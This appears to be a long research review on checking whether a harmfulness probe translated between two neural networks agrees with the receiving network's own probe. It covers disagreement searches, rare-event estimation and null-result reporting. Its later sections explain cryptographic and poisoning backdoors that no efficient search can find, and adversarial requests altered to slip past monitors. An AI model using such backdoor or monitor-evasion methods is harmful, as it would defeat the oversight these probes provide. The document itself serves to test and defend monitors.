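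In text translation, round trips detect real errors but may add little to other checks. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) translated English versions of Pali texts back into Pali and compared the wording with the originals. Reviewing the 20 percent of passages with the worst round trips would have found 67.1 percent of the major errors. A score based on how unusual the source was and how far the translation differed from other translations found 71.0 percent. Adding the round trip to that score raised its AUROC only from 0.820 to 0.832. The sample of 3,000 passages deliberately included many risky ones, so these rates don't apply to the whole collection.

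*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) is more optimistic. It notes that awkward phrasing or the wrong level of formality in the intermediate text can disappear on the way back, but finds that modern language models mostly avoid this problem. Text has an advantage over activations here, because learning from human writing strongly pushes a translator to use words with their usual meanings, while training a map only to return A's vectors does not push it to use B's coordinates as B does.

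An easy test for concept translations would be to fit T and T′ separately on one domain, run both networks on several others, and check whether the round-trip error predicts the direct error ‖T(h_A(x)) − h_B(x)‖. The round-trip error should also predict where the translated probe and B's own probe disagree, and do so better than the distance to the nearest anchor, which needs no return map. The test should include inputs on which the map reverses a concept, since a round trip is most likely to miss those failures.

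## How can one search for inputs on which translated concepts disagree?

Inputs on which a map reverses or loses a concept may be so rare that an ordinary test set contains none. Suppose a translated probe and the receiving network's own probe disagree on one request in 10,000. Someone who checks 500 random requests by hand has a 95 percent chance of finding none of these disagreements. But both probes can be run on a million requests without any labels, and they will disagree on about 100. One can also search beyond the requests people have sent by altering an input until the probes disagree.

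### The algorithm

Let w be the readout of B's own probe for the concept. On B's representation it gives B's own score, wᵀh_B(x), and on the translated representation it gives the translated score, wᵀT h_A(x). The gap is the difference:

gap(x) = wᵀ(T h_A(x) − h_B(x))

The search has six steps:

1. Choose a concept, freeze both networks, T and w, and set a threshold for each score on ordinary inputs.
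2. Collect real inputs from several domains on which the two verdicts agree.
3. Change an input so that the gap grows in either direction, under a constraint that keeps the input plausible.
4. Stop when the verdicts differ or the budget runs out.
5. Ask people, or another judge, for the correct verdict.
6. Run the baselines (the original probe in A, a refitted map and a native probe) to assign a cause.

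This version needs both networks and a native probe, which needs labels to train. A company without labels for B can use A's old readout w_A and look for inputs x that make w_Aᵀ(h_A(x) − T′h_B(x)) large, where T′ maps B's representations back to A's. This difference is the old monitor's score on A minus the translated monitor's score on B. If A no longer runs but B has a native probe w, the company can compare the translated readout r with w inside B, using (r − w)ᵀh_B(x).

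A large gap doesn't guarantee different verdicts. If both thresholds are 0 and the scores are 5 and 3, the gap is 2 but both probes flag the input. To look for different verdicts directly, the search can maximise

min{translated score, −own score}

which is positive only if the translated probe flags the input and B's own probe doesn't. Swapping the two scores finds the opposite kind of disagreement.

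### A linear case

Suppose an input has two adjustable features and both scores are linear in them. The translated score has gradient (3, 1) and B's own score has gradient (3, −1). Moving the input 0.5 along the second axis raises the translated score by 0.5 and lowers B's own by 0.5, which creates a gap of 1. Moving it 0.5 along the first axis raises both scores by 1.5 and creates no gap. If the move along the first axis pushes a harmless request over both thresholds, both scores misclassify it but still agree.

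For real networks, the gradient of the gap is

J_A(x)ᵀTᵀw − J_B(x)ᵀw

where the Jacobians J_A and J_B record how each representation changes with the input. (T here stands for the map's matrix, since the offset doesn't affect the gradient.) In the example this is (3, 1) − (3, −1) = (0, 2), so the search moves along the second axis only. An ordinary attack on B's own probe follows (3, −1) instead. A step of length 0.5 in that direction raises B's own score by 1.58 but opens a gap of only 0.32, because the translated score rises by 1.26.

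The first axis can still help. Suppose both scores start at 2 and both thresholds are 0. Moving 0.5 along the second axis gives scores of 2.5 and 1.5, so both probes still flag the input. Moving instead two thirds of a unit backwards along the first axis and 0.22 forwards along the second gives 0.22 and −0.22. The gap is 0.44 rather than 1, but only the first probe flags the input. A search that maximises the minimum above finds moves like this because it brings the input to the boundary, where a small gap is enough to make the probes disagree.

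### Controversial stimuli

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, used a similar objective to compare image classifiers as models of human vision. To find an image that classifier A takes for a 7 and classifier B for a 3, they maximised

min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

where p_A(7) is the probability A assigns to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if all four conditions hold. If B becomes 95 percent sure that it also sees a 7, the last term drops to 0.05 and so does the score. They started from random noise, followed the gradient, and generally kept images that scored at least 0.75. For the digit classifiers they estimated the gradient numerically, which requires only the networks' outputs. For classifiers of small photographs they computed it exactly, which requires the weights.

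Images generated to make two ordinary classifiers disagree usually looked meaningless to people, even though the networks confidently classified them as different digits. One classifier made this mistake despite having been trained on many images without digits. If one of the two networks had learned to model how digits look, and not only how to tell them apart, people could usually recognise the image as the digit that network had chosen.

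Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte then showed 30 people 720 synthetic digits and 100 ordinary ones. A generative network predicted people's judgements best over the whole set, but on the ordinary digits, the ordinary classifiers predicted them better than the generative ones did. So performance on inputs found by a search is a poor guide to performance on ordinary inputs.

In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte points out that two models that disagree about a digit can both be wrong, for instance when people see no digit. For a yes-or-no concept such as harmfulness, one of two conflicting answers must be right, unless the input is too nonsensical for the question to have an answer.

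### Are the inputs too unnatural to matter?

A company may learn little about its users' requests from a disagreement about noise. Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024) therefore prefer real images in *Let's disagree to agree*, which produce the kind of representations and behaviour that researchers want to compare. Golan and his co-authors consider natural images necessary but insufficient, because a network with many parameters can match people on images like its training data while using quite different features. Synthetic images can reveal this difference.

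One compromise is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this with BigGAN, a network that turns random numbers and a class setting into a picture. They searched over 130 numbers: 128 for BigGAN's noise input and two for the mix of the two target classes. They also capped the length of the noise vector at 11.5, slightly above its typical length of 11.3 in BigGAN's training, to keep the search near inputs the generator knows. For classifiers A and B with target classes a and b, they minimised

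−log p_A(a) − log p_B(b)

which approaches zero only if each classifier is nearly certain of its own target.

The optimiser, CMA-ES, uses no gradients, so it works even if a company can see only a classifier's class probabilities. In each round it draws 22 candidates from a distribution, scores them, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones. A run lasted at most 500 rounds, so each classifier scored at most 11,000 candidate images.

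The four classifiers, ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, were all adversarially trained on ImageNet. Reznik and colleagues combined each of the six pairs of classifiers with each of the 56 ordered pairs of eight classes, such as lion and race car. They ran the search eight times for each combination, 2,688 runs in total, and kept the three best images per combination. These runs supplied 991 of the 1,008 images they wanted, and extra runs supplied the rest. Sixty people then chose between the two target classes, with ten judging each image.

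| Predictor of one person's choice | Images it was tested on | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made to split it from another classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Those made to split two other classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust classifiers | All | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine people | Those made to split each of the four classifiers | 85.0–86.8% |

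The figures in the first row have to average 50 percent, because every choice matches exactly one of the two classifiers that disagree on an image. One classifier could still have matched people much more often than the others, but none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier matched 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the choices. Agreement with people stayed near 50 percent even on images that all ten people put in the same class. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between adversarial accuracy and agreement with people across the 17 other classifiers.

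The consistency of people's choices is good but incomplete evidence against the objection that such images are meaningless. People had to pick one of two classes and couldn't answer "neither", and the images don't always look natural. The search is also limited to images the generator can produce. A generator trained on ImageNet is unlikely to produce a scanned form or medical image on which a translation fails.

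How natural an input must be also depends on who might send it. If the concern is a new group of ordinary users, the search should produce requests they might write. An attacker can send any text the system accepts, so a harmful request followed by a string of nonsense is a realistic input if it gets past the monitor. In that case, the search only has to ensure that the request stays harmful.

### Differential testing

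Software testers often give the same input to two programs that should do the same job, and treat any difference in the results as a sign of a bug. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied this to neural networks. They start with a real input that every network puts in the same class c, pick one network F_j at random, and follow the gradient of

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁F_j(x)[c] + λ₂f_n(x)

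Here F_k(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c. The first term keeps the other networks' prediction at c, while the second lowers the probability that F_j assigns to c. The last term raises the output of a neuron n that earlier tests haven't activated, so that the search doesn't keep finding the same flaw. The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ balance these terms. Computing the gradient requires access to the networks' weights.

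The search constraints imitate real changes. For photographs, the search could change only the overall brightness or add dark patches, like dirt on a lens. For Android malware, it could add entries to an app's manifest (the file that lists its components and permissions) but couldn't remove any or touch the code, so the altered app still worked as malware. Similarly, a search over harmful requests could add text around a request without changing the request itself.

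Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets. From 2,000 starting inputs, they found between 789 and 2,000 differences per network, and generating each one on a laptop took less than a second on average. One driving network correctly steered left on one image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

With the neuron term, the search found 10 to 14 percent fewer differences in three tests on digits, but diversity, measured as the average distance from the starting input, rose by 7 to 30 percent. Average distance is a weak measure of diversity because all the inputs could have moved in the same direction. For a translated concept, it would be more useful to count the distinct topics, languages or formats that the disagreement inputs cover.

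Inputs on which two networks disagree are harder to find when the networks are similar. When the training sets of two digit networks differed by one example out of 60,000, the search found no difference within 1,000 steps. With 100 different examples it took 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it took 257. A search comparing a chat model with its lightly fine-tuned successor may therefore need many steps before finding no disagreement is much evidence that the models agree.

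Differential testing also can't find mistakes that all the networks share. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that two image classifiers, VGG16BN and ResNet34, gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of 7,500 deliberately difficult images (42 percent). Pei and colleagues had expected shared mistakes to be rare, because developers usually train their networks independently. Two harmfulness probes trained on the same labelled requests could easily share a mistake, such as relying on those requests' writing style. A test of the translation should therefore include some labelled inputs on which both probes agree.

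Pei and colleagues labeled the inputs they found by majority vote among the networks. With only a translated probe and a native probe, any disagreement is a tie, so the correct label has to come from another source.

### Principal distortions

Instead of comparing verdicts, one can compare how strongly two networks react to small changes. Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, measure a network's sensitivity to a small change ε in an image as

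d(ε) = √(εᵀJᵀJε) = ‖Jε‖

where J is the network's Jacobian at that image. This is how far the representation moves. The matrix JᵀJ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how easily small changes can be detected, under the assumption that the representation carries equal Gaussian noise in every coordinate. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) had used the same matrix to find the changes that a single model predicts to be the most and least visible.

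To separate two networks, one looks for the pair of changes u and v that maximises

|log(d_A(u)/d_A(v)) − log(d_B(u)/d_B(v))|

Suppose A's representation moves by 4 for u and by 1 for v, while B's moves by 1 and 4. The log ratios are then 1.39 and −1.39, so they differ by 2.77. If B's representation instead moved by 8 and 2, the difference would be zero, because B would be twice as sensitive as A to both changes. For more than two networks, Feather and colleagues maximise the variance of the log ratio, so two changes per image are enough for any number of networks. The older approach finds the extreme changes for each network separately, so it needs two per network, which adds work if people have to judge them all.

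They computed these changes for 100 photographs. AlexNet, an older image classifier, was more sensitive to changes in textured areas, and ResNet50 to changes in smooth ones. Training on Stylized ImageNet, which is meant to reduce reliance on texture, hardly affected this difference. When they included adversarially trained versions of both networks, the changes separated the networks by training method instead of architecture. The method needs gradients, and its guarantee holds only for tiny changes to the original image. If a network's response is strongly nonlinear near that image, the predicted sensitivity may be wrong even for modest changes.

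For concept translation, the method has a more serious limitation. Suppose R is a full rotation or reflection from A's space to B's. The Jacobian of the translated representation is RJ_A, and

(RJ_A)ᵀ(RJ_A) = J_AᵀRᵀRJ_A = J_AᵀJ_A

The sensitivities are therefore the same for every R, including one that reverses harmfulness. Principal distortions can show where A and B react differently, which helps in choosing starting inputs, but they can't show whether a Procrustes map is right. The gap can show this because it keeps the sign of the score.

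Methods that compare whole sets of inputs also can't detect a wrong rotation if they rely on distances and angles between inputs, which a rotation doesn't change. For example, *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) optimises sets of faces so that six vision models predict different patterns of similarity among them. Layers from different models predicted similar patterns for random faces, but for the optimised faces each layer's pattern was clearly distinct from those of all the other models.

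### Ranking a large pool of real inputs

The simplest way to keep inputs natural is to collect many real ones and rank them by disagreement. Wang and colleagues ran eleven ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr. For each pair, they selected the images with the largest disagreement among those on which both classifiers were at least 80 percent confident.

Disagreements can also be weighted by how serious they are. One measure, based on a hierarchy of word meanings, scores confusing a drake with an American coot as 0.0037 and confusing a fountain with a church as 0.0859. A monitor's disagreements could be weighted in a similar way, so that a missed bomb recipe ranks above a missed insult.

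The method needs only the classifiers' outputs. With m classifiers and k images per pair, people label at most m(m − 1)k/2 images, however large the pool is. Eleven classifiers and 30 images per pair would require at most 1,650 labeled images. The competition found counterexamples that distinguish VGG16BN from ResNet34, although the two have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet's test images.

Cheung and colleagues used 1,355 vision models to rank images in two existing datasets by agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen models give an image the same label. For example, if ten models split evenly between two labels, agreement is 40/90, or 0.44. Even among accurate models, the 1,000 images with the lowest agreement produced much more disagreement than the full set. Because these images were a minority, an average over the whole dataset would mostly hide their disagreement.

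The largest gaps in a big pool are partly due to chance. If the gaps were pure noise with a normal distribution, the largest of 100,000 would usually be more than four standard deviations from the mean. A company should therefore also rank the inputs by the gap between two native probes trained on different samples of the same labelled data. If the largest gaps there are about as big as those between the translated and native probes, they reflect ordinary variation between probes rather than a fault in the translation.

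### Searching through text

A search through text has to choose among whole words or whole sentences, because words can't be varied gradually the way the brightness of a photograph can.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, compared nine language models on eight-word sentences. For a pair of models, they replaced words in a natural sentence to make it less probable under one model while keeping it at least as probable under the other. They then swapped the models' roles, which gave two sentences that the models ranked in opposite order. This search requires only the sentence probabilities. They also selected such pairs from natural sentences in Reddit comments.

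One hundred people judged which sentence in each pair they would be more likely to encounter. The nine models predicted these judgements about equally well on random pairs of natural sentences. Their accuracy differed clearly on the selected pairs and even more on the synthetic pairs, where the three weakest models fell well below 50 percent. GPT-2 predicted people's choices best, but it also made some striking errors. For example, it gave "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a higher probability than "You can reach his stories on an instant", although all ten people who saw this pair chose the second sentence.

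A search can exploit a plausibility constraint that only requires one language model to assign the text high probability. People systematically preferred the original natural sentences to synthetic ones that a model had rated at least as probable. Requiring high probability under several different models should make the constraint harder to exploit, but people should still read the texts that pass.

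Word replacement also takes a lot of computation. With 20 words and 50 possible substitutes for each, trying every one-word replacement takes 1,000 runs of both networks, and the search has to repeat this after each change. If the networks' weights are available, one can use the gradient of the gap with respect to each word's input vector to estimate which substitutes to try first.

The alternative is to have language models write many candidate inputs and then rank the inputs. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) has a model expand a few instructions into a large pool, then selects those on which two chat models' replies differ most. It also favors variety among the selected instructions, so that one kind of failure doesn't fill the list.

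Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, use an objective close to the concept gap. They compare reward models, which score replies and so guide the training of chat models. For a prompt q with two replies, a₁ and a₂, they look for the largest value of

|[s_A(q, a₁) − s_A(q, a₂)] − [s_B(q, a₁) − s_B(q, a₂)]|

where s_A and s_B are the two reward models' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They rewrote prompts from six benchmarks to make them more varied and complex, drew 1,000 of them, and collected five replies to each from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models they kept the ten largest disagreements. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which reply was better in these 450 cases.

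The ten reward models agreed with this judge between 24.9 and 91.6 percent of the time. Their ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, a fixed benchmark, and the model in last place did much worse than its benchmark rank suggested. The average agreement was 49.9 percent, as expected if the two models in each pair almost always preferred different replies. However, the results depend on a single AI judge, and one extreme score compresses all the others when the scores are rescaled.

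The same objective would work for a concept. One could write a harmful and a harmless version of each request and look for pairs that the translated and native probes rank in opposite orders. Any constant shift in a probe's scores cancels out, so the search doesn't depend on thresholds, which are unreliable in a new domain. Luo and colleagues need only the reward models' scores, but this search needs both networks' activations.

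### From outputs to translated concepts

None of these works searches for disagreements about a translated concept. They all compare outputs or whole representations:

| Method | What they compared | Access | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial stimuli (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte) | Class outputs | Class probabilities, or weights for exact gradients | One search per pair of networks and pair of classes |
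| Search through a generator (Reznik and colleagues) | Class outputs | Class probabilities | Up to 11,000 images per run |
| Differential testing (Pei and colleagues) | Class outputs and steering | Weights | About a second per difference |
| Principal distortions (Feather and colleagues) | Whole representations | Weights | One search per starting image |
| Pool ranking (Wang and colleagues, Cheung and colleagues) | Class outputs | Predicted labels, plus confidence for the 80 percent filter | One run of each network per image |
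| Word replacement (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues) | Sentence probabilities | Sentence probabilities | Many runs per sentence |
| Model-written candidates (Luo and colleagues) | Reward scores | Reward scores | Writing the pool, then one run per reply |

Two studies from earlier sections come closer to such a search. Alpman and Altun let an attacker adapt prompts to a translated monitor's score, but such an attack lowers that score without keeping the classification from B's own probe unchanged. Athanasiadis and colleagues built inputs that A represents alike and compared B's responses to them, which tests whole representations rather than a single concept.

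The algorithm needs few changes. A pool search uses the gap instead of the difference in outputs, and a gradient search also has to backpropagate through T. A concept has only one score per network, so the search doesn't have to go through pairs of classes. The evidence that the search would work is still indirect, and text is probably harder than images. A sensible first attempt seems to be to rank a large, varied pool of real requests by gap, then use those with the largest gaps as starting points for rewriting.

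### Finding the cause

The search selects inputs on which the map being tested does badly, so comparing it with baselines on those inputs is biased against it. In the ImageNet experiment, classifiers agreed with people about 50 percent of the time on images that targeted them and 65 to 72 percent on images that targeted other classifiers. A new map will also tend to do better on inputs found against the old one, even if it is equally bad overall. If refitting the map seems to fix the problem, one should therefore run the search again against the new map and compare how many disagreements the two searches find with the same budget.

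The new anchors should resemble the input that the search found but not include it, because a flexible map could fit that one input perfectly without translating similar inputs any better.

Disagreement inputs can also help find the data that caused the disagreement. Pei and colleagues trained one digit network on clean data and another on data in which 30 percent of the 9s were labelled 1. They generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1, then looked for the most similar training images. This identified 95.6 percent of the mislabelled images. For a translation, one could look up the anchors nearest to each disagreement input in A's representation. If there are none nearby, the map was probably fitted without evidence about such inputs. If there are many and the map fits them well, the more likely cause is a direction in which those anchors hardly vary, or one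 of the two probes.

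## What does it show when a search finds no disagreement?

An input on which the two probes disagree shows that they differ, but a search that finds no such input may have missed one. How strongly a null result suggests that the probes agree therefore depends on how the search chose its inputs and how likely it was to find a disagreement if one existed.

### Random tests

Suppose the translated probe and B's own probe disagree on a share p of all requests. The chance that n independent random requests contain no disagreement is

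(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the two verdicts disagree on a fraction p of requests, the chance that n independent tests find no disagreement is about e^(-pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n tests without a disagreement, the 95 percent upper limit on p is therefore about 3/n. For 600 requests the limit is 0.5 percent. For 20,000 it is 0.015 percent, which could still mean 150 disagreements a day in a system that handles a million requests. Lowering the limit to one a day takes three million requests without a disagreement. That may be practical, because comparing two verdicts requires no labels.

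The limit applies only to the distribution the requests came from. Suppose 0.01 percent of requests are in Turkish and the probes disagree on all of them. A sample of 20,000 has a 14 percent chance of containing no Turkish requests, and the limit of 0.015 percent would then be correct. But if the company launches in Turkey and Turkish requests rise to 10 percent of the total, the probes will disagree 100,000 times a day. The limit also doesn't cover inputs a search produces by modifying earlier attempts, since those aren't independent draws from the company's traffic.

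Testing each request once can also miss failures. If a monitor reads B's activations while B writes a reply, its verdict can change from one reply to the next, because chat models choose words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five chat models. Depending on the model, 0.3 to 16.6 percent of the requests got a harmful reply when the model always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 17.9 to 99.5 percent of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

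Some of that increase may come from errors by the AI judge that labelled the replies. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply to 63 percent of the requests. A search for rare disagreements has the same problem if an AI judge decides which probe is right.

### Estimating events that are too rare to sample

Low-probability estimation tries to measure how often an event happens when it is too rare to appear in a random sample. The standard method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, then

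P(event) = E_q[ p(x)/q(x) · 1(event on x) ]

where 1(event on x) is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose the probes disagree only when a request contains a certain word, which appears in one request in a million. If q includes the word in half of all requests, about 500 of 1,000 draws will show a disagreement. Each counts for 0.000001/0.5, or two millionths, so the estimate is 500 × 0.000002/1,000, which is one in a million. But someone has to know, or find, a q that favours the right word. Otherwise the estimate will almost certainly be zero.

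In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods of estimating the probability that a particular token is a model's top prediction, when that probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used small language models with one, two or four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal strings and Spanish words. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times. To get the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs.

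Two of the methods use importance sampling. One raises the probability of input tokens that increase the target token's score, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high target score, so it can also make use of the combined effects of tokens.

The other two methods don't need to find any input that causes the event. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each final activation into a component along one important direction and a remainder, then combines every component with every remainder. This turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the component and the remainder are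 independent.

The table shows typical errors as factors, calculated from the squared errors in log probability. A value of 5 means that estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of five.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal distribution | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
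| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

These figures make the methods look better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities. The rescaling also added a constant, which turned estimates of zero into plausible small numbers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They found that without the rescaling, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events, which is equivalent to a search that finds nothing.

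Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in steps. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If half the activations pass each of 20 steps, the estimated probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased than those of quadratic logit decomposition, which tends to overestimate the rarest events, but they were more scattered. When underestimates were penalised much more than overestimates, quadratic logit decomposition scored better. A company that mainly fears missing a danger might therefore prefer the older method.

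Both methods work on activations, so they can count activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu tested the same small models as Wu and Hilton. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

ARC has also tried to avoid sampling altogether. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, starting from normally distributed inputs. With the computation needed for about 5,700 random samples, their method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30 percent. That many samples would usually contain no such events. However, the networks had random weights, and the method has good guarantees only for such networks, so trained networks remain an open problem.

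For chat models of practical size, the best results concern rare replies to a fixed request. Angell and colleagues used a steering vector to make a model less safe, sampled replies from the steered model, and reweighted them to match the original model. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

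Nobody seems to have applied these methods to translated concepts yet. They should apply, because whether the probes disagree depends on only two numbers, the translated score and B's own score. One could run many ordinary requests, model how the two scores vary together, and estimate how often they fall on opposite sides of their thresholds. This could work even when search can't. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. The weakness of any such estimate is that it assumes the pattern in common inputs extends to rare ones.

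### Rare triggers

A backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a network's behaviour when the input contains a trigger, violates that assumption. Suppose B behaves normally unless a request contains three particular tokens in a row, in which case its own harmfulness score drops to zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, three random tokens have a 1 in 125 trillion chance of matching the trigger.

Fitting the map cannot reveal the backdoor if none of the anchors contain the trigger. Let B′ be B without the backdoor. B and B′ compute identical representations for every input without the trigger, so these anchors produce exactly the same map for both networks, with the same error on held-out clean inputs.

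A gradient-based search works better when part of the trigger changes the score a little, because it can then build the trigger step by step. If only the complete trigger changes the score, the search has no gradient to follow.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are out of reach of every efficient search, under standard cryptographic assumptions. They gave two kinds of construction:

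| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| What the attacker changes | Adds a part that checks for a digital signature | Only the random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or for ReLU networks, finding a planted clique in a random graph is hard |
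| Who can't detect it | Anyone who can only query the network | Anyone, even with the weights and training data |
| Does one triggered input reveal how to make others? | No | Yes |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part, and changes its answer if it is. The attacker can trigger the backdoor on almost any input with a small change, such as altering the last digits of a loan amount. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built a version for image classifiers that hides the signature in the least significant bits of pixels (*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*).

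Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, but still could not find an input that triggers it. B's network and its own probe together form a classifier, so an attacker could supply a version with a signature backdoor. Without the key, no efficient search can find an input on which this version's verdict differs from the clean version's. A search for disagreements will therefore give the same result for both versions, even though the attacker can reverse the backdoored version's verdict on any request.

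The theorem shows that an attacker can create such failures, not that ordinary training does. An untampered network may still fail on rare inputs that are hard to find, but the theorem is no evidence for or against this. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from natural adversarial examples, which anyone might discover and which usually require much larger changes to the input. The random-feature result also applies to networks whose first layer keeps its initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

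An attacker who controls only the labels in the training data has less power, as *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves. If ordinary training can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If nobody can learn the rule efficiently, training can't install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the backdoored models followed it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and defenders learned it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both scored about 50 percent, which is chance. But the defenders started with labelled examples of triggers, and a company whose search has found nothing has none. The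 proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights, tamper with the randomness used in training or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

Some defences don't require finding the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to an input can disable a backdoor that relies on a change smaller than the noise, but they warn that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design around it. A company can also verify how a supplier trained the network, but it must also check the random numbers used in training.

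### Does agreement under attack show a shared concept?

An attacker may alter harmful requests until B's own probe classifies them as harmless. If the translated probe does the same, the search finds no disagreement even though both probes are wrong. Golan and colleagues note that an input that causes one model to err may cause another to make the same error.

They give an example of how this can happen without an attack. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to distinguish pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image. Two networks that did this would agree on a phone picture of a wolf, because both would label it a pet.

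Agreement on attacked inputs is still evidence about the translation. Suppose an attack reduces each probe's accuracy to 40 percent on a balanced set of requests. If their errors were independent, the probes would agree on about 52 percent of them. If they agree on 97 percent, the map has evidently carried over whatever the attack exploits. This is a good sign for the map, but it doesn't show that the probes detect harmfulness, so it is useful to report accuracy alongside agreement.

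Research on networks trained to resist attacks supports the same conclusion. Jones and colleagues (2022), in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*, found that networks with different architectures became more similar as they became more robust. Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched robust networks to ordinary ones. The stitched networks kept good accuracy on clean images. Their accuracy on attacked images fell when the join came after the first few layers, but recovered when it came near the end. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that late layers are easy to match because both networks encode the same set of classes there.

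Later work makes the recovery harder to interpret. Athanasiadis and colleagues' stitches gained robustness that neither original network had, so a stitch trained on attacked images can itself supply the robustness. But their invariance-aware method also showed that pairs of robust networks were the most similar, so robust training seems to make networks rely on more similar features. Reznik and colleagues' comparison with human choices showed that these need not be the features people use.

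### What a null result should report

A report of a search that finds no disagreement should first state the search budget: the number of starting inputs, the number of steps or queries for each, and whether the search had access to the weights. It should also state how many runs converged. For some pairs of digits, Golan and colleagues' optimiser never found an image on which the two networks disagreed clearly enough, but such an image may still exist.

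The report should also state which inputs the search could produce. A search that can add at most 20 English words to a request can't find a trigger in Turkish or in a long document.

Neither fact shows whether the search could have succeeded. For that, one can plant disagreements on purpose and run the same search on the altered system. The cheapest way is to alter the map, replacing T with T + auᵀ. This changes the translated score by

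(wᵀa)(uᵀh_A(x))

If ordinary requests hardly vary along the direction u, the verdicts change mainly on unusual inputs that lie far along it. The score changes smoothly along u, so a gradient search should find these disagreements fairly easily. A harder test is to fine-tune a copy of B so that its verdict changes only when a particular phrase appears.

Kaneko's second experiment shows why the planted disagreements should vary in difficulty. Each backdoor required between one and ten phrases to appear together. Piccolo, an existing search method, proposed possible triggers, and a defender tried to learn the rule using the backdoored model's replies as labels. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as using correct labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy within 10,000 examples.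 A null result from this method would therefore be strong evidence against a two-phrase trigger but weak evidence against a ten-phrase one.

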